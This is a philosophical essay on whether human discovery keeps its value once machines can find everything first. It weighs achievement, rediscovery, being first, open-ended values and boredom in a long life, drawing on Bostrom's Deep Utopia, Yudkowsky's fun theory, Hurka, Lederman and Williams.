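Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that leads to some product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the summit isn't. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm. On Bradford's perfectionist account, achievement is valuable because difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason. The product can be worthless in itself, as standing on top of a mountain is.

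Tomas's month of work was certainly difficult, but it is less clear that it was competent. In his lectures, Hurka counts a pursuit as competent if it uses a method with close to the best available chance of success. An Olympic sprinter who is one of three equal favourites and wins by running as well as she can has achieved something, even though her chance was only about 30 per cent. A lottery winner hasn't achieved anything by winning, because even the best method of winning has almost no chance. By this test, if Tomas wanted to know whether the theorem was true, a month of algebra was a poor method, because he could have looked it up in a minute. His proof is an achievement only if his goal was to prove the theorem without help.

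That makes it a game as the philosopher Bernard Suits defined the term. In 1978 he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there. Hurka recounts in the New Statesman (2019) that Suits imagined a utopia whose inhabitants can have anything at once, even complete scientific understanding, and concluded that they would spend their time on games. One of them builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than ordering them by telepathy, which he could also do. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the think tank IEET, draws on Hurka to argue that a life spent entirely on games would allow a kind of flourishing.

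Hurka points out that games lack the good of producing something valuable that would not otherwise exist. That good makes an activity better in itself, which is why people admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. A doctor in Suits's utopia could work through every step of a hard diagnosis, but a button would have cured the patient anyway. Rediscovery is therefore still valuable for its difficulty, but not for helping others. Hurka thinks such a utopia could still be better on balance than any world that needs people's work.

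The examples in this literature show little about how much finding out is worth. Pritchard imagines a scientist who works on an experiment to detect the Higgs boson but chooses to hear the result from colleagues when she could easily watch it herself. He thinks she lacks a virtue that a good inquirer should have. But he assumes she would give up nothing by watching, so the example shows only that finding out is worth something. Bradford is similarly modest about washing clothes with a washboard, which counts as an achievement on her account because it is difficult. She thinks people have better achievements to pursue.

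### Being first

Tomas came second to a machine, and before long every human researcher might. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Lederman asks whether that would be a real loss. A philosopher who grew up with scientists as his heroes, he dreads the prospect. But he imagines learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved a great many people whom the alien had not. Lederman concludes that a discovery's value lies in what it brings, whether joy, understanding or the solution to a practical problem.

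The example works because the alien's discovery never reached Earth. Suppose instead that hospitals everywhere already stocked penicillin and Fleming hadn't heard of it. His work would have saved nobody, and most people would think it mattered less. So even if being first is worthless in itself, it usually matters as a means, because whoever comes second has less left to contribute.

Lederman thinks work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, but he doesn't think discovery is. He accepts that people would lose something valuable if such work disappeared, but thinks love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for that loss. He also thinks some truths are worth understanding even if a machine discovered them first. A commenter on the essay objected that most people, unlike academics, can't find meaning in projects that nobody needs. Lederman replied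 that academics may be worse at finding such meaning than others, because so much of what they value comes from their jobs.

He still grieves, and he compares the loss to that of a language. In Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's parents live, the local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and several kinds of chestnut porridge, but young people no longer speak the dialects. People can reasonably mourn them without wanting to return to a time when meals were less certain. Researchers could likewise mourn their way of life and still agree that the world had become better without it.

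### A world that keeps changing

We can test whether continuing change is good in itself by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, each generation of mathematicians rediscovers the same thousand theorems, and the answers stay in a sealed archive until they finish. In the other, each generation finds a thousand new theorems. Happiness, understanding and effort are equal in both worlds, and none of the theorems has a practical use. Only someone who values change for its own sake, or values being first, has a reason to prefer the second world.

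Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, comes close to valuing change for its own sake. Its manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues that physics favours systems that capture and use ever more energy, and that civilisation should embrace this tendency and grow. It expresses no special loyalty to biological life. But the fact that physics favours a process, such as rusting, is not by itself a reason to help it along. Growth is also different from discovery. A civilisation that covered the galaxy with identical factories, or identical happiness machines, would use more energy every year but might never have a new idea.

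Danaher's position is less extreme. In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, he prefers to picture utopia as a horizon that moves as people approach it, and he has since argued for studying how values might change. A society can be open to new values without wanting change for its own sake, since it could examine many new ideals and reject them all.

### Whether today's ideals are mistaken

The best argument for open-ended value is that present ideals are probably wrong somewhere. For most of recorded history, educated people in many societies defended slavery. If a government in 1700 had made its ideals permanent, it would have preserved that mistake. People today have no good reason to think they are the first generation without errors this large, and they can find such errors only by continuing to argue, listen and try other ways of living.

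Some values may be impossible to notice under present conditions. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares them to stars, which are too faint to see while the sun is up. Preventing pain and injustice is so urgent now that it obscures what he calls quiet values, such as upholding a tradition or giving one's life a beautiful shape. If he is right, nobody could list everything that matters by thinking harder today, because some values would become noticeable only after the urgent problems were gone.

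A hedonist can accept this argument, because she may be certain that only pleasure counts and still not know which experiences feel best or which machines feel anything. Suppose she could fill the galaxy with the best happiness machines now known and run them for ten billion years. Waiting a thousand years for more research would reduce the total pleasure by one ten-millionth. If the research had even a 1 per cent chance of doubling each machine's pleasure, the expected gain would be 100,000 times the loss.

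But her reason to inquire would fade once engineers understood bliss well enough, whereas someone with the open-ended view would always have a reason. The argument also applies only to inquiry that might change people's minds about value, so it doesn't directly support writing operas or proving theorems about tilings. And it depends on inquiry correcting more mistakes than it introduces, but a society could argue itself out of a good ideal. Inquiry might even lead people to favour pleasure. Bostrom suspects that people who look down on engineered bliss would change their minds if they tried it.

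### Whether novelty can run out

If people keep looking, they might eventually run out of things worth finding. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man named Peer who lives as software has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier he studied the brain for 67 years, wrote more than 300 comic operas and proved new results in group theory. He has altered his mind so that each pursuit absorbs him completely.

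Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) replies to Egan. It is part of a series on what he calls fun theory, which asks how much fun the universe offers and whether people could use it up. He means the fun that comes from problems that are neither trivial nor impossible and that teach something new. A first Rubik's Cube teaches general ideas, such as using a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others alone. A larger cube after that teaches much less, so learning uses up fun, and clever people use it up faster.

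Each increase in intelligence makes some old problems dull and brings new ones within reach. Chimpanzees, for example, probably can't solve a Rubik's Cube at all. Yudkowsky argues that the gains are larger than the losses, because the number of problems a brain can represent grows exponentially with its size. Even if the number of worthwhile problems grew only with the square of brain size, there would be more of them at each level of intelligence than anyone could get through before wanting to move on.

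He takes the busy beaver problem as a hint that deep ideas never run out. Some Turing machines, which are very simple computers, run for ever when started on a blank tape, while others eventually stop. The busy beaver number for N is the largest number of steps that any machine with N internal states takes before stopping. The numbers for N = 1 to N = 4 are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the number for N = 5 is 47,176,870. The number for N = 6 is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below.

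No single method can find all the busy beaver numbers. Anyone who had one could tell whether a given machine ever stops by running it for the busy beaver time and checking whether it was still running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for telling this exists. So larger machines must keep behaving in ways that no earlier rule fully covers. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive.

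Interesting problems might run out even if new ones never do. One commenter on the essay could not see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving another table leg. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on minds that keep growing. He thinks some ideas are too large for a human brain, while Egan seems to think people can understand anything that is understandable. If Egan is right, bigger brains would open up fewer new problems than Yudkowsky expects. Exact repetition is a remote worry either way, because 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. But insights as surprising as the first Rubik's Cube could run out much sooner.

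People would also have to care about the new problems. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) doubts that abstract puzzles could hold anyone's attention for a million years, and suggests attaching existing emotional drives to them so that each step towards a solution brings its own tension and reward. This is uncomfortably close to what Peer did to himself, except that Peer learned nothing from his table legs.

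### Life when effort is no longer needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where AI has gone well and human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the end of paid work a fairly superficial problem. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement becomes pointless, because tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit Ines's brain so that she understood the theorem without studying it.

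Bostrom responds to this loss of purpose with what The Independent calls "five rings of defence". The innermost is pleasure, which he tells Clearer Thinking might be the most important single thing. The second is rich experience, such as delight in beauty or in understanding a truth, and the third is activities worth doing for their own sake. The fourth is artificial purposes, like a golfer's. The outermost is purposes that depend on other people. For example, if a bride wants her friend to write a wedding speech himself, an AI can't do it for him, however good its speech would be.

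Happiness machines would have only the innermost of the five rings. But none of the rings requires anyone to discover anything new. People could enjoy truths that machines had found long before, and could set themselves the task of rediscovering them. Bostrom's utopia could therefore be a sterile future in the strict sense and still contain knowledge, skill and friendship.

According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. Such a person could take an interest in ever finer differences. Some pleasures also renew themselves, so the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Bostrom thinks that even a civilisation that could develop no further need not be monotonous, since it might keep making new patterns under fixed rules, as a kaleidoscope does.

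Hammerton admires much of the book but thinks it leaves the main question open. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom never defends it systematically against rival theories. He adds that the book lacks a conclusion explaining why such a remote problem deserves so much attention.

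Alexander doubts that artificial purposes would last if everything were known. If scientists could calculate from a person's genes and training exactly how much she would ever lift, weightlifting would hardly be a sport. Rediscovery has the same weakness, since Tomas might become discouraged if a machine could tell him beforehand that he would find his proof on the twenty-third day.

### Boredom in a very long life

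Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable. His example, from a play by Karel Čapek, is Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir and has been 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character already has. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams thinks any immortal faces a dilemma. If her character stays the same, her experiences will eventually lose their meaning. If it changes enough to make them fresh, she has little reason now to look forward to that later life, because its pleasures will belong to someone with different concerns.

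John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again, but good food, music and sex regain their appeal after a while, much like Bostrom's tea. Fischer also argued that a gradual change of character is less alarming than Williams suggests. Most people of 70 no longer have the interests they had at seven, but they don't think the child they were has died. Yudkowsky's idea of growing minds depends on this second reply.

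Williams's argument concerns a single person who never dies, so it counts against immortality more than against a world without discovery. If people live for 80 years, the Rubik's Cube is new to every child. A civilisation could discover nothing for a million generations without any of its members running out of things to learn.

Designers, or a strict pleasure maximiser, might also remove boredom altogether. Williams thought of boredom as something like a perception of how little a person's surroundings offer her. Removing it would leave her life as poor as before and stop her from noticing. A hedonist would answer that a poor life doesn't harm her if she can't feel that it is poor.

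### Whether interest requires suffering

People who prize discovery can be accused of being willing to let others suffer to keep life interesting. Suppose a machine could cure a disease that kills a million people a year, and human researchers could find the cure in ten years. If we waited for them, ten million people would die, and the value of humans making the discovery could not plausibly justify that. Lederman raises this objection to his own view, calling it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away the chance to be a hero.

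Valuing discovery doesn't commit anyone to waiting, because something can be good without being worth the evil it depends on. Hurka recalls a similar case from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought compassion for real pain was a greater good than compassion for imaginary pain, but accepted that the best possible world would contain no real pain.

Most inquiry doesn't depend on any such evil. It needs difficulty and the possibility of failure, and the person who chooses the problem usually bears the frustration. A machine could release a cure at once but withhold a theorem that nobody is waiting for, so that Tomas can try to prove it first. Resources are a harder problem, since a laboratory that studies tilings uses money that could relieve pain. This problem is serious as long as anyone suffers avoidably, but much less so in a civilisation rich enough to pay for both.

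Real danger is harder to defend. Alexander discusses Bostrom's idea of zones without rescue technology, for climbers who think climbing Everest counts only if they might die. He asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse and calls for help. Inquiry rarely needs such zones, because a failed proof is a real failure even if nobody gets hurt. In his 2002 essay, Yudkowsky would happily see the fear of snakes disappear along with the snakes. He is less sure about altruism, because in a perfectly safe world nobody could save a loved one's life. He considers keeping a little managed unhappiness so that people could still help one another, but hopes for a better solution.

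### Whether a future can be pleasant, stable and inquiring

These arguments leave room for a future that is pleasant, stable and inquiring at once. People can enjoy hard problems, as Pearce's blissful chemist does, and the supply of problems seems likely to last a very long time. A society could also keep some things fixed, such as protection from violence and the freedom to criticise, while its knowledge and ways of life kept changing. Inquiry conflicts with stability when it could produce a weapon or persuade people to abandon those protections. A society that wanted to be all three would have to restrict the most dangerous research and accept some risk from the rest, so it could not be completely stable.

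Whether a comfortable sterile future would be a grave loss depends on what a person values:

| What the person values | When a sterile future is a grave loss |
|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | If discovery ends before anyone finds the most pleasant experiences |
| Knowing | If people stop learning, or discovery ends with the most important truths still unknown |
| Finding out | If people stop working things out, including things that machines already know |
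| Being first | Always, though a future in which machines make every discovery is just as bad |
| Continuing change | Always |

For anyone who values pleasure or knowledge, it matters a great deal when discovery ends. If it had ended in 1800, surgeons would still operate without anaesthetics and nobody would know about evolution. If it ended after ten million years of successful research, the loss might be slight. An early end would be worse on all these views if today's ideals are mistaken, because people could no longer find out which view was right.
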